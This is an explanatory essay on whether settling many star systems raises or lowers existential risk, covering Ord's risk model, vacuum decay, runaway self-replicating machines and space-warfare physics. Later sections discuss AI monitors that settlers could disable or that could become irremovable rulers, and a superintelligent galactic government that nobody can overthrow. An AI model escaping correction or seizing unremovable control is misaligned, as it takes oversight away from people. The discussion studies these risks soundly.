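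Finding reactor waste on the Moon would prove that somebody's machines had been here, whatever their purpose. We would learn much less about hunters from finding none, because seven small machines could have come from another star or been built in the outer solar system without ever using the Moon.

Ellery also suggests looking for gifts that a visiting probe might have left in return for using our solar system's resources. A gift might be buried on the Moon with material from asteroids, where only a civilisation with sufficiently advanced technology could detect it and dig it up. He thinks an obvious gift would be a universal constructor, the machine at the centre of von Neumann's scheme for self-replication.

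## Does settling more star systems make a civilisation safer?

Settling more star systems makes humanity safer from some disasters, because if one settlement is destroyed, the others survive. But each new settlement is also one more place where other kinds of disaster could start. Even if no alien machines are hiding nearby, settlers might one day release dangerous machines of their own.

### The backup argument

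Suppose each settlement has a chance $q$ of failing in any century, and survivors can resettle whatever was lost. If failures are independent, the chance that all $n$ settlements fail in the same century is $q^n$, so each new settlement multiplies the chance of total loss by $q$. If $q$ is 10%, the chance of total loss is 10% with one settlement, 1% with two and 0.1% with three.

In a comment on JordanStone's 2025 post, Toby Ord noted that a civilisation has some chance of surviving forever even if its number of settlements grows only logarithmically. Suppose it has one settlement in the first century, three in the tenth, five in the hundredth and nine in the ten-thousandth, a million years from now. It then has $1 + 2\log_{10} t$ settlements in century $t$, and its chance of losing them all in that century is $0.1/t^2$. This chance shrinks so quickly that the civilisation has about an 84%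 chance of never losing them all.

Settling more star systems makes a civilisation safer from asteroid impacts, which strike one planet at a time. A correlated risk is a danger that can start in one settlement and destroy all of them. If nobody can resist it, the other settlements provide no backup. As Ord put it, a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

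### Ord's model

Ord combined the two effects in a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance, $r$, of destroying every planet. As long as one planet survives, its people can restore the others. The total risk per century is

$$1-(1-q^n)(1-r)^n \approx q^n + nr$$

where the approximation holds while both terms are small.

| Planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
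|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 5 | 10 in a million | 5 in a million | 15 in a million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 105,000 | practically zero | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Adding a sixth planet lowers the backup risk by 9 in a million and raises the risk that one planet destroys everyone by 1 in a million. A seventh lowers the backup risk by only 0.9 in a million and raises the other risk by another 1 in a million, so six is the safest number. If each planet were a thousand times less likely to destroy everyone, the safest number would rise only to nine.

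Ord called the model overly simple and its figures arbitrary. In the model, a civilisation could settle about 105,000 planets before it faced as much danger as it had on one. If it went on to fill a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would be in more danger than if it had stayed on one planet.

A civilisation that stopped at six planets would not be safe forever either. At a risk of 7 in a million per century, it would lose everything after 14 million years on average, about as long as a slow wavefront takes to cross the galaxy. Ord thinks a civilisation has to cut its risk by some constant fraction every century to survive indefinitely. A slower decline can also be enough if the risks add up to a finite total, as they do in the 84% example.

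### The cumulative argument

JordanStone argued that in a galactic civilisation somebody will almost certainly start such a disaster eventually, however unlikely any one star system is to do it. The post makes the argument in words and with a graph adapted from a talk by Ord. If each of $n$ systems has a chance $p$ per year of starting the disaster, the chance that at least one does so within $t$ years is

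$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

Suppose $p$ is $10^{-12}$, so that a single system would average one disaster every trillion years. A billion systems accumulate a trillion system-years in 1,000 years, so the chance of at least one disaster in that time is 63%. After 10,000 years it is 99.995%. Keeping the chance to 1% over a billion years would require a $p$ of about $10^{-20}$.

The formula assumes that $p$ never changes. If the billion systems instead halved their risk every century, the chance that the disaster would ever happen would be only 13%. Expansion makes the total risk harder to limit, because new systems keep adding to it. Suppose settlers spread at a twentieth of the speed of light through stars as closely spaced as those near the Sun, while the risk in every system falls by 5% per century. To keep the chance of the disaster ever happening below 10%, the risk per system would have to start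 below about one in 12 million per century, compared with one in 190 for a civilisation that stayed in one system.

Ord thought it would be a huge challenge to reduce the risk fast enough if a civilisation added billions of places within a few centuries. A civilisation cannot add star systems that fast, because even at light speed its settlers could reach no more than about 12 million stars in their first thousand years.

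Nobody knows $p$, and this uncertainty also matters. One commenter, MichaelStJules, suspected that JordanStone was treating the years as more independent than they are. He compared the situation to flipping a coin that may have heads on both sides, where tails means disaster. Each head makes it more likely that tails is impossible. For example, if there is a 50% chance that no such disaster is possible and a 50% chance that $p$ is $10^{-12}$, the overall chance of disaster can never exceed 50%. If a billion systems then survive for 5,000 years, the chance that such a disaster is possible falls to 0.7%.

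JordanStone replied that a galactic civilisation would have to know that its coin always lands heads, not just 99.9999999% of the time, and was unsure how it could know this. The reply is fair, because if $p$ were $10^{-17}$, a billion systems would almost certainly survive the first 5,000 years, so they would learn very little from surviving. Over a billion years, the same $p$ would make disaster almost certain.

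### Who counts as an actor?

Ord thinks a well-governed star system need not be as weak as its most irresponsible or unlucky citizen, but the galaxy may be as weak as its most irresponsible or unlucky system. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might therefore double the chance that one triggers a disaster, because any of them could decide not to make safety a priority. Doubling the population within a system need not have the same effect.

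This is more convincing for projects that a government would almost certainly notice. Loeb imagines a particle collider as large as the Oort cloud, the vast shell of comets around the Sun, which nobody could build in secret. A small group might be able to hide a ten-tonne seed factory like the one in Ellery's lunar plan. If so, the number of people able to build one would matter as well as the number of governments.

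The systems may not act independently, either. If they all ran the same software, they might all make the same choice, in which case a billion of them would add little more risk than one. But identical systems are poor backups, since a flaw that destroys one could destroy the rest. Another commenter on JordanStone's post saw closer correlation between systems as a possible solution, but worried about what it would do to liberalism and to the variety of ways people could flourish.

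### Vacuum decay and machines

Vacuum decay best fits the assumption that nobody can resist the disaster, because once it starts, it will reach everyone except those whom cosmic expansion has already carried out of range. These formulas apply only to decay that people trigger. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* describes a natural version that would start by chance, so having more settlements would not make it more likely.

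*Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of 20 physics experts, who on average gave a 46% chance that our vacuum is metastable, and so able to decay. Their estimates fell evenly into three groups, at 0–10%, 50% and 70–95%. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on JordanStone's post, pointed out that the experts thought it considerably less likely that technology could trigger the decay. *Destroying the universe* considers this very unlikely with the resources of one solar system. But if it ever became possible, any sufficiently advanced civilisation could destroy most of the future's value on its own, so the post advises against letting everyone settle space without restrictions.

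People can in principle resist replicating machines, so releasing them does not always mean losing everyone. If $s$ is the chance that a release destroys every settlement, the cumulative formula becomes

$$1-(1-ps)^{nt}$$

JordanStone guessed 75% for $s$, and several commenters expected defenders to do better. If $s$ were 1%, the chance of disaster in the earlier example would reach 63% after 100,000 years instead of 1,000. A constant $s$ below one therefore only postpones the disaster.

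But $s$ may fall as a civilisation grows, because the machines have to defeat every settlement. If each of the other settlements has an independent chance $d$ of holding out, then $s = (1-d)^{n-1}$, and the backup argument works again. It works less well if there is a chance $c$ that the machines can overcome every defence anyone has:

$$s = c + (1-c)(1-d)^{n-1}$$

The table uses Ord's figures, with $r$ now the chance that a planet releases the machines, and sets $d$ at 10%.

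| Planets | Disaster nobody can resist | Machines, $c$ = 0 | Machines, $c$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 7 in a million | 4.5 in a million | 4.8 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | practically zero | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | practically zero | 9.5% |

(Chance per century of losing every planet.)

For a large civilisation, then, nearly all the risk from machines comes from $c$. Self-improvement would tend to raise $c$, because machines that lost one battle could redesign themselves before the next. Shared technology would also raise it by giving many settlements the same weakness.

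Even where the table gives practically zero, the losses could be appalling. With a million planets, somebody would release machines about once a century, and each release would destroy about 90% of the planets. The model assumes that the survivors rebuild before the next release, which they might be unable to do if the machines stayed.

### Settlements that cannot start a disaster

Ord suggested making almost all settlements incapable of starting a disaster on this scale. If only $m$ of the $n$ planets could start one, the approximate risk becomes $q^n + mr$. A million planets would then be about as safe as six if only six of them could start one.

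Some of these settlements might have no people and only harvest energy for later projects. In others, people might live in fairly low-tech utopias, or in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. Ord's alternative was to identify every correlated risk in advance and protect against each with several layers of safeguards.

These restrictions suit vacuum decay better than replicating machines. Low-tech people could hardly fight off the machines or resettle lost planets, so they would be poor backups. An outpost without people would depend on automated factories and repair robots, which might themselves get out of control if they could build copies of themselves.

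### Torres, Deudney and Ćirković

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space increases existential risk. JordanStone recalls him arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and its actions would be beyond our control.

The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species with different cultures, politics and religions. Torres expected these species to live in constant fear of one another and often be at war, much as Thomas Hobbes imagined people would without a government. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*.

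Ćirković objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays in ancient empires. He thinks only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. According to *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* in Nautilus, distance would help by making a unified tyranny hard to maintain. But a ban on dangerous machines would be equally hard to enforce.

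Ćirković traces aggression to natural selection and expects our descendants to leave it behind once technology, not biology, shapes their minds. Yet he also argues that an AI devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips, leave more descendants and fill the universe with its values. This is also natural selection, and the winner closely resembles a self-replicating probe with no stopping rule. Ord's calculations don't require anyone to be aggressive, since an accident would be enough.

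Torres also wrote about weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart every star in the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. That is a good objection to a single enormous weapon, but killing a civilisation takes far less energy. A dose of 10 kilojoules per square metre is enough to ruin an Earth-like planet's ozone layer. Delivering that dose to one Earth-sized planet at each of a hundred billion stars would take about 1.3 × 10²⁹ joules, which the Sun emits in less than six minutes. Replicating machines could collect the energy at each star, so nobody would have to send it across the galaxy.

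Ćirković doubts that anyone would cross interstellar space for plunder, because defenders would have great advantages and there would always be billions of undefended stars. This makes sense for raiders who want resources, but replicating machines could use undefended stars to multiply before they attack anyone. Ćirković also suggests that fanatics would find it easier to spread their beliefs by radio or self-reproducing software than by war. Such software could be a correlated risk if it damaged the systems that received it.

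Ćirković defends expansion on the grounds that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". In Ord's model this is true up to about 105,000 planets. Ćirković also cites the asteroid test, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. That natural risk is traditionally the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity, about $10^{-8}$ per year. Ord's one-in-a-million chance per century is the same size, so a single planet could just about pass the test, but a million such planets would together have a 63% chance per century of destroying everyone.

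His reply also raises a problem for staying at home. If aliens exist, people who give up expansion leave the galaxy's resources to them and remain an easy target. In the cumulative formula, staying at home removes only our own share of $n$. That would do little to reduce the risk of vacuum decay if thousands of alien civilisations could trigger it, and it would leave us with fewer backups if somebody released machines.

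### The vulnerable universe

In February 2026 JordanStone returned to the subject under the name "vulnerable universe hypothesis", which comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The name recalls Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* defines this as the view that at some level of technology, civilisation is almost certainly destroyed unless people take extraordinary preventive measures. A vulnerable universe requires dangers that can destroy a civilisation spread across many stars, while Bostrom's hypothesis also covers technologies that threaten only one planet.

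JordanStone now argued that disaster becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful (able to start it), divergent (making their own decisions) and abundant (living in many places). Removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. For instance, if advanced civilisations tended to agree on moral questions, they might all refuse to take the risk. But the agreement would have to be almost complete, because in a galaxy of a hundred billion systems, one exception in every million systems would still add up to 100,000.

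The 2026 post expresses less certainty than the first that such dangers exist. JordanStone's estimate of the chance that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varied from day to day between 20% and 70%. The post also says that self-replicating spacecraft could be easy to defend against, unless somebody releases them in uninhabited space and they have time to grow in power.

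## Can the threat be contained once machines are loose?

If somebody had released self-replicating machines that no longer obeyed anyone, people would want to know how far the machines could have gone, how much harm they could do and how likely they were to win. A limit on one implies very little about the others.

The machines cannot travel faster than light, so if they left home 10,000 years ago, they are still within 10,000 light-years of it. This limit is certain but not very reassuring, because about a billion stars could lie inside that distance.

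Physics also limits the harm the machines can do, but the limit is far too high to protect anyone. Six minutes of the Sun's energy output could ruin the ozone layer of a planet at every star in the galaxy.

A lower limit would have to come from defences, and self-improvement makes those hard to trust. If a defence stopped 1,000 attacks in a row by machines of one design, we could be 95% confident that it fails against that design less than 0.3% of the time. But we would know very little about how it would do against a redesigned machine, especially one that had studied why the first 1,000 failed. The most dependable defences would exploit constraints that no redesign can remove. For example, a machine that uses energy has to give off heat, and a machine that stops at a star has to slow down first.

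The machines' chance of winning depends partly on whether space is offence-dominant or defence-dominant, that is, whether the attacker or the defender usually wins when both have equal resources.

### Two opposing guesses

JordanStone estimated a 75% chance that self-replicating machines would end a galactic civilisation, largely because they believed that attackers win at the limits of technology. Countries take thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. JordanStone could not think of a defence that would stop a probe able to observe it and redesign itself in response. They admitted that most people consulted disagreed. By February 2026, JordanStone had come to expect that basic physics would favour defenders.

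Lukas Finnveden doubted that the machines would win. Stross's scenario is about killing civilisations before they have advanced technology, but Finnveden thought an advanced civilisation could probably watch for any weapons the machines were building and destroy them in time. He put the chance that space favours attackers over defenders below 50%, but said he had only one argument for this and was not very confident. Another commenter, Sharmake, went further in a reply to JordanStone, arguing that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless we are badly wrong about physics.

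These are all personal judgements. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak evidence, because a missile crosses the Earth in about half an hour, while an attack on another star takes years. JordanStone's main example of an irresistible weapon was vacuum decay, which would be just as deadly without replicating machines.

### Dodging a beam

Finnveden argues that to destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area, and that the target can spoil the attacker's aim by moving unpredictably.

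Let the target be at a distance $D$. The light that shows the attacker where it is takes $D/c$ to arrive, and the beam takes just as long to get there. If the target can accelerate at $a$ in any direction, by then it can be as far as

$$\frac{1}{2}a\left(\frac{2D}{c}\right)^2 = \frac{2aD^2}{c^2}$$

from where the attacker expected it.

A beam fired at a target 10 light-years away is aimed using light that left the target 10 years earlier, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat accelerating at one millionth of a metre per second squared can move about 1.3 AU. For a habitat of five million tonnes, that acceleration requires a force of only about half a tonne's weight on Earth.

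The attacker could respond by covering the whole disc in which the habitat might be. The table is for an attacker who controls the entire output of a star like the Sun. The last column shows how long this attacker would take to deliver 30 gigajoules to every square metre of the disc, which is roughly enough to vaporise rock to a depth of one metre.

| Distance | Age of the information when the beam arrives | How far the habitat may have moved | Power per square metre of the disc | Time to vaporise a metre of rock |
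|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 2 hours | 26 metres | No need to spread the beam | Almost none |
| 1 light-year | 2 years | 2 million kilometres | 31 megawatts | 16 minutes |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 1.3 AU | 3 kilowatts | 4 months |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 133 AU | 0.3 watts | 3,100 years |

At 10 light-years, a beam spread over the whole disc would be only about twice as bright as sunlight at the Earth, and a habitat could easily survive it. The attacker would do better to sweep a narrow beam across the disc, so that each spot gets its energy in a single flash. Even then, destroying one habitat would take a star's entire output for four months, and the beam might still miss it.

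The area of the disc grows with the fourth power of the distance, so dodging is very effective at 100 light-years and nearly useless at one. Machines that can copy themselves could counter dodging by building their next laser closer to the target.

The habitat moves the full 1.3 AU only if it pushes in one direction for all 20 years. If it chose a new direction at random every year, it would typically end up about a third of an AU from its expected position. With the fusion engine that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a habitat that kept dodging this way for a million years would also use about 70% of its starting mass as fuel.

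A planet cannot dodge in this way. Giving the Earth the same acceleration would take a force of 6 × 10¹⁸ newtons, and the same kind of engine would need a fifth of the Sun's power to produce it. The engine would use up most of the planet's mass in a million years. If the planet stays in its orbit, an attacker can calculate where it will be.

### Machines that steer

A machine that travels to its target can keep looking and correcting its course. At a distance $r$, a machine moving at nearly the speed of light sees the target as it was $r/c$ ago and will arrive about $r/c$ from now. The target therefore has twice as long to move as the machine has to steer. Steering is also less effective at high speed, because a sideways acceleration $A$ aboard the machine looks like only $A/\Gamma^2$ from outside, where $\Gamma$ again stands for $1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. To follow a target that accelerates at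 $a$, the machine needs about

$$A = 4\Gamma^2 a$$

At 0.9c, the Lorentz factor $\Gamma$ is 2.3, so following the habitat requires an acceleration of about 21 millionths of a metre per second squared. Very small thrusters could manage that, so dodging gives almost no protection.

Steering is much harder at extreme speeds. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a ship with a $\Gamma$ of about 10,000. If it accelerated sideways at about 1 g, it would shift by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year of flight. By the formula above, following the habitat would take about 40 times that acceleration. Defenders would have almost no warning, since light that left the ship a year before its arrival would reach them only 0.15 seconds ahead of it. But they could scatter matter in its path beforehand. Hunters would therefore do better to travel somewhat slower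 so that they can still steer.

Destroying a machine in flight takes far less energy than launching it. A 30-gram machine at 0.8c carries 1.8 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, and about 300 kilojoules would vaporise it. Finding it is the hard part, because it gives off only about 4 watts of heat as it coasts. At a distance of one light-day, a telescope one kilometre wide would collect about one photon a second from it, and the machine would arrive six hours after that light.

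A machine must stop before it can copy itself, and braking reveals its presence, just as it would reveal refugees. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks an invasion fleet travelling between galaxies might take thousands of years to slow down, and that even magnetic sails would give off noticeable heat.

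This argument works well against large fleets, but less well against very small machines. If a 30-gram machine gave off all 200 megawatts from its braking as visible light, the same kilometre-wide telescope a light-year away would collect about one photon every three seconds. Defenders would probably have a better chance of noticing what the machine builds after it arrives.

### War between galaxies

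Millidge argued in detail that defenders have the advantage in space warfare in a 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, with each side using all the stars in its galaxy. He warned that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about the details.

Rob Wiblin explained the analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A whole galaxy's lasers might focus 10³⁵ watts on a planet 2.5 million light-years away. Wiblin said this would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds, but dividing the energy needed to destroy it by the lasers' power gives about two milliseconds. Stars, planets and anything fixed around them would be easy targets, including the Dyson swarms that Sharmake considered so safe. The two claims are compatible if Sharmake was thinking of attackers with far fewer stars.

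A careful defender would therefore take the stars apart and keep their hydrogen in billions of habitats on shifting orbits. Each habitat could carry enough fuel for billions of years, although it would use energy less efficiently than a Dyson swarm. The defender would also build huge sensor networks, spread dust along likely attack routes and hide weapons for striking back. Millidge concluded that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain.

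He assumed that both sides were equally capable, fully developed and well prepared, but thought a surprise attack could destroy a young civilisation with far fewer resources.

Much of the defender's advantage also comes from the distance between galaxies. If a projectile leaves Andromeda at 0.9c, the light from its launch arrives about 280,000 years before the projectile. At the same speed, a launch from a star 10 light-years away would give 13 months of warning.

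The argument about cost is also weaker for replicating machines, because whoever releases them pays only for the first few. And someone who wants everyone dead has no reason to care whether the war makes a profit.

Wiblin acknowledges that an attacker would ideally have replicators established inside the defender's galaxy, where they could strike with far less delay. He thinks the defender could stamp them out, but only with monitoring that works almost perfectly while under attack. Machines released by people in our own galaxy would have this advantage from the start.

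### How quickly defenders have to act

*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulates fights over planets with Lanchester's equations, a simple model of battle. If $R$ and $G$ are the sizes of the two forces, then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -gG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -rR$$

where $g$ and $r$ measure how quickly each fighter on one side destroys the other side's fighters. The quantity $rR^2 - gG^2$ stays constant during the battle, so the red side wins if $rR^2$ is greater than $gG^2$ at the start. Because the numbers are squared, twice as many fighters can defeat opponents who are nearly four times as effective. Ten doublings make up for a millionfold disadvantage.

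The model leaves out hiding, surprise and distance, so it cannot predict the result of a real war. But it shows why defenders have to act quickly against machines that copy themselves. Suppose the nearest defenders are 10 light-years away and travel at 0.5c. They learn of an outbreak after 10 years and take another 20 to arrive. The table shows how much the machines multiply in those 30 years, and how much more effective the same number of defenders would have to be than if they had been there when the outbreak began.

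| Time for the machines to double | Growth in 30 years | Extra effectiveness the defenders need |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1.04 times | 1.09 times |
| 5 years | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 year | 1 billion times | 10¹⁸ times |

The defenders could send more machines instead of better ones, but they would have to choose the number 20 years before the battle, using information that was already 10 years old. Finnveden's plan to watch for weapons and destroy them would therefore work well against slow replicators like Freitas's. Against fast ones, it would need defenders in the same system as the replicators, even if nobody lived there.

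### Machines that nobody can recall

Wiley argued that hunters starting from behind cannot catch a front that keeps moving outwards. This is reassuring for refugees travelling with the front, but by the same argument nobody could catch runaway machines there. A radio message could easily overtake the machines, but it would help only if they still obeyed orders.

Faster pursuers could eventually catch up. If the machines' front moves at 0.05c and has a 1,000-year head start, pursuers whose front moves at 0.06c need 5,000 years to reach it. By then the machines have spread 300 light-years in every direction, and the pursuers have about 400,000 star systems to clear.

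Defenders further out could instead build a barrier ahead of the machines. A shell 10 light-years thick at a distance of 100 light-years contains about 4,500 stars. If each guarded star has a 0.1% chance of letting a machine through, the barrier has only a 1% chance of holding. For the barrier to have a 99% chance, each star's guards would have to fail less than once in 450,000 cases. Even then, machines that could make longer hops might fly past it.

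Defence-dominance would make the problem worse once machines had settled a star system, because a system that is easy to defend is hard to take back. In a comment on JordanStone's post, Aviel Parrack made this point about cruel civilisations, which nobody could overthrow if defenders had the advantage. Parrack once took comfort in the idea that small groups could hide between the stars, where the machines would not bother to look, but came to think this wasn't good enough. People might survive, but if machines used almost everything else in the galaxy, humanity would still lose most of its future.

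Settlers might be easier to catch than machines. JordanStone suggested that faster ships could overtake an early interstellar mission and invite its crew to accept common rules. If the mission had a 100-year head start at 0.01c, a ship travelling at 0.1c would catch it in 11 years. In a reply to Finnveden, JordanStone accepted that this would be much harder if the settlers had already built self-replicating probes.

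### Guards sent in advance

If defenders have to be nearby when an outbreak starts, someone has to send them in advance. In *The end of the worlds*, Sandberg suggested that self-replicating probes could set up warning systems across a large region, or act as "police probes" that enforce their programmers' rules. The probes would have to reach each system before anyone else, but could then attack an outbreak while it was still small.

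The guards would need little material. A 500-ton guard at each of a hundred billion stars would together have the mass of an asteroid about 35 kilometres wide. The danger is that the guards would themselves be armed, self-replicating machines, already in place around every star. Sandberg warned that ruthless or uncaring guards could silence every new civilisation.

Suppose that each system has a chance $p$ per century of releasing deadly machines, and that guards reduce the chance that a release destroys everyone from $s$ to $s'$. Let $g$ be the chance per century that the guards in one system turn on people and go on to destroy everyone. If these chances are small, guards make people safer only if

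$$g < p(s - s')$$

If $p$ is one in a million and guards cut $s$ from JordanStone's 75% to 5%, then $g$ must be below 0.7 in a million. Guards have to be more reliable when the original danger is rarer.

Guards would also make mistakes. From a distance, a runaway replicator may look much like an ordinary, fast-growing automated factory. If a hundred billion settled systems each built one such factory per century and the guards misjudged one in a million, they would attack 100,000 ordinary factories every century. They could not ask for advice first, because a reply from even 10 light-years away would take 20 years.

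In the discussion of JordanStone's post, Jacob Watts proposed a much weaker system that would look only for dangerous technology, instantly delete everything else it saw, and alert others instead of attacking. JordanStone doubted that help could arrive before someone triggered vacuum decay. Replicating machines would allow more time, but not necessarily enough. If help came from 5 light-years away at 0.5c, it would arrive 15 years after the alert was sent. If the machines doubled every year, there would by then be about 33,000 times as many.

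### Monitors and a common constitution

A commenter called Buck thought people would find a way to enforce laws, for instance by sending AI monitors with settlers to stop them from doing anything forbidden. Finnveden agreed. He expected interstellar settlement to be slow and difficult enough that very capable AI would come first and have plenty of time to find solutions, provided people had learned to make it share their goals.

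Because the monitors are in the settlements, they do not have to wait for instructions from Earth. But the settlers control the power supply, the spare parts and the factories that make new computers, so the monitors can't enforce much unless they can stop the settlers from altering them. That power would make the monitors rulers the settlers can never remove, with nobody nearby to help if the monitors go wrong. If every settlement used the same monitor, one flaw could also disable the protection in all of them.

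Monitors also don't constrain people who leave without them. Sharmake expected AI to improve so quickly that such people would have little time to escape their home civilisation's control. JordanStone worried that interstellar missions might begin before anyone had built a trustworthy superintelligence.

In a comment on JordanStone's post, Ord proposed binding every settlement to a common constitution, which could forbid hostile acts, preparations to build advanced weapons, and improper attempts to seize new territory. A constitution needs less surveillance than a monitor if most settlements want to obey it. But Ord recognised that it would not solve everything, because settlements that agree and mean well can still have accidents.

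Agreeing on rules and enforcing them would also be slow. A proposal sent from one side of the galaxy to the other would take 200,000 years to get a reply, and a settlement that broke the rules might be far stronger by the time anyone arrived to stop it. JordanStone suggested that a central authority send out changes at the speed of light, like software updates. This would be faster than waiting for everyone to agree, but a forged or mistaken update could spread to every settlement.

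Sharmake hoped that acausal trade could replace some of this communication. In acausal trade, each side predicts what the other would agree to and acts on that prediction without exchanging messages. JordanStone was not confident enough to rely on it, and thought other civilisations might prefer to eliminate their rivals. Acausal trade would not help against an accidental release or a simple machine that cannot make such predictions.

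### JordanStone's six requirements

JordanStone set out what a government would need in order to prevent disasters across a galaxy:

- It must spread ahead of human settlers, or at least with them.
- Nobody must be able to overthrow, manipulate, bypass or escape it.
- It must know every possible way to cause a galactic disaster or suffering on an enormous scale.
- It must be able to observe any activity that could lead to either.
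- It must have enough power to stop anyone from causing them.
- It must find new alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of them.

JordanStone said that the requirements for knowledge, observation and power basically describe God, and thought people might need to create a superintelligence before settling other stars. JordanStone also admitted that the plan sounds authoritarian.

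Nobody could verify that a government knows every possible danger. JordanStone guessed that the post named fewer than half of the dangers that could end a galactic civilisation. Self-improving machines add to the problem because they can invent new methods after the government has finished its list.

The rule that nobody can overthrow the government is riskier still, because it prevents anyone from correcting a government that has bad goals or makes a serious mistake. JordanStone suggested that a back door might allow a galactic disaster if the government failed to prevent enormous suffering, on the view that extinction could be better than such suffering. But anyone who found the back door could use it to cause the disaster the government was supposed to prevent.

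Parrack proposed separating power from privilege. Specially designed machines would have enough force to prevent disasters but very little freedom to use it for anything else. Everyone else could act freely within wide limits, without comparable weapons, and people could amend the rules as their values changed. This would be safer than giving one superintelligence unlimited authority, if engineers could prove that the machines would stay within their limits. Parrack presented this system as a goal and did not claim to know how to build it.

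JordanStone also considered going further than Ord's uninhabited outposts, by keeping everyone in one solar system and having probes bring resources home. That would still send many machines across the galaxy.

### Waiting before leaving

JordanStone's most practical proposal was to ban interstellar travel until people understand the dangers and know how to govern a galaxy. A ban would sacrifice very little at present. According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), fusion rockets and laser-driven sails are the most promising methods, and both still need major development. JordanStone cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the first crewed interstellar mission at 2248, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2116.

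Even a long delay would put very few galaxies out of reach. By Ord's figures, waiting 1,000 years would lose about 3,000 galaxies, or roughly one part in 5.5 million of the volume we could otherwise affect. The larger drawback is that everyone would remain around one star in the meantime. If staying there added a 1% risk of extinction per century, a century's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a later disaster by more than about one percentage point.

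Jelle Donders, another commenter on JordanStone's post, thought it clearly good to settle questions of government before anyone can build self-replicating probes that travel faster than half the speed of light. He was less sure that waiting would help once people can build them, because probes spreading in many directions might allow some people to survive a disaster at home.

A ban on crewed ships would not stop anyone from launching a small replicator, so it would also have to cover machines, though not all of them. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* describes swarms of cheap, light sails that would fly past nearby stars, and much heavier fusion rockets that could carry enough fuel to stop. A sail that cannot stop at its destination cannot build copies of itself there. People could therefore explore the nearest stars with sails while banning any probe that can both stop and build.

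Such a ban would be easiest to enforce while interstellar launches require enormous, conspicuous projects. Enforcement would become much harder if a small group could hide a self-copying factory on an asteroid and use it to build a launcher.
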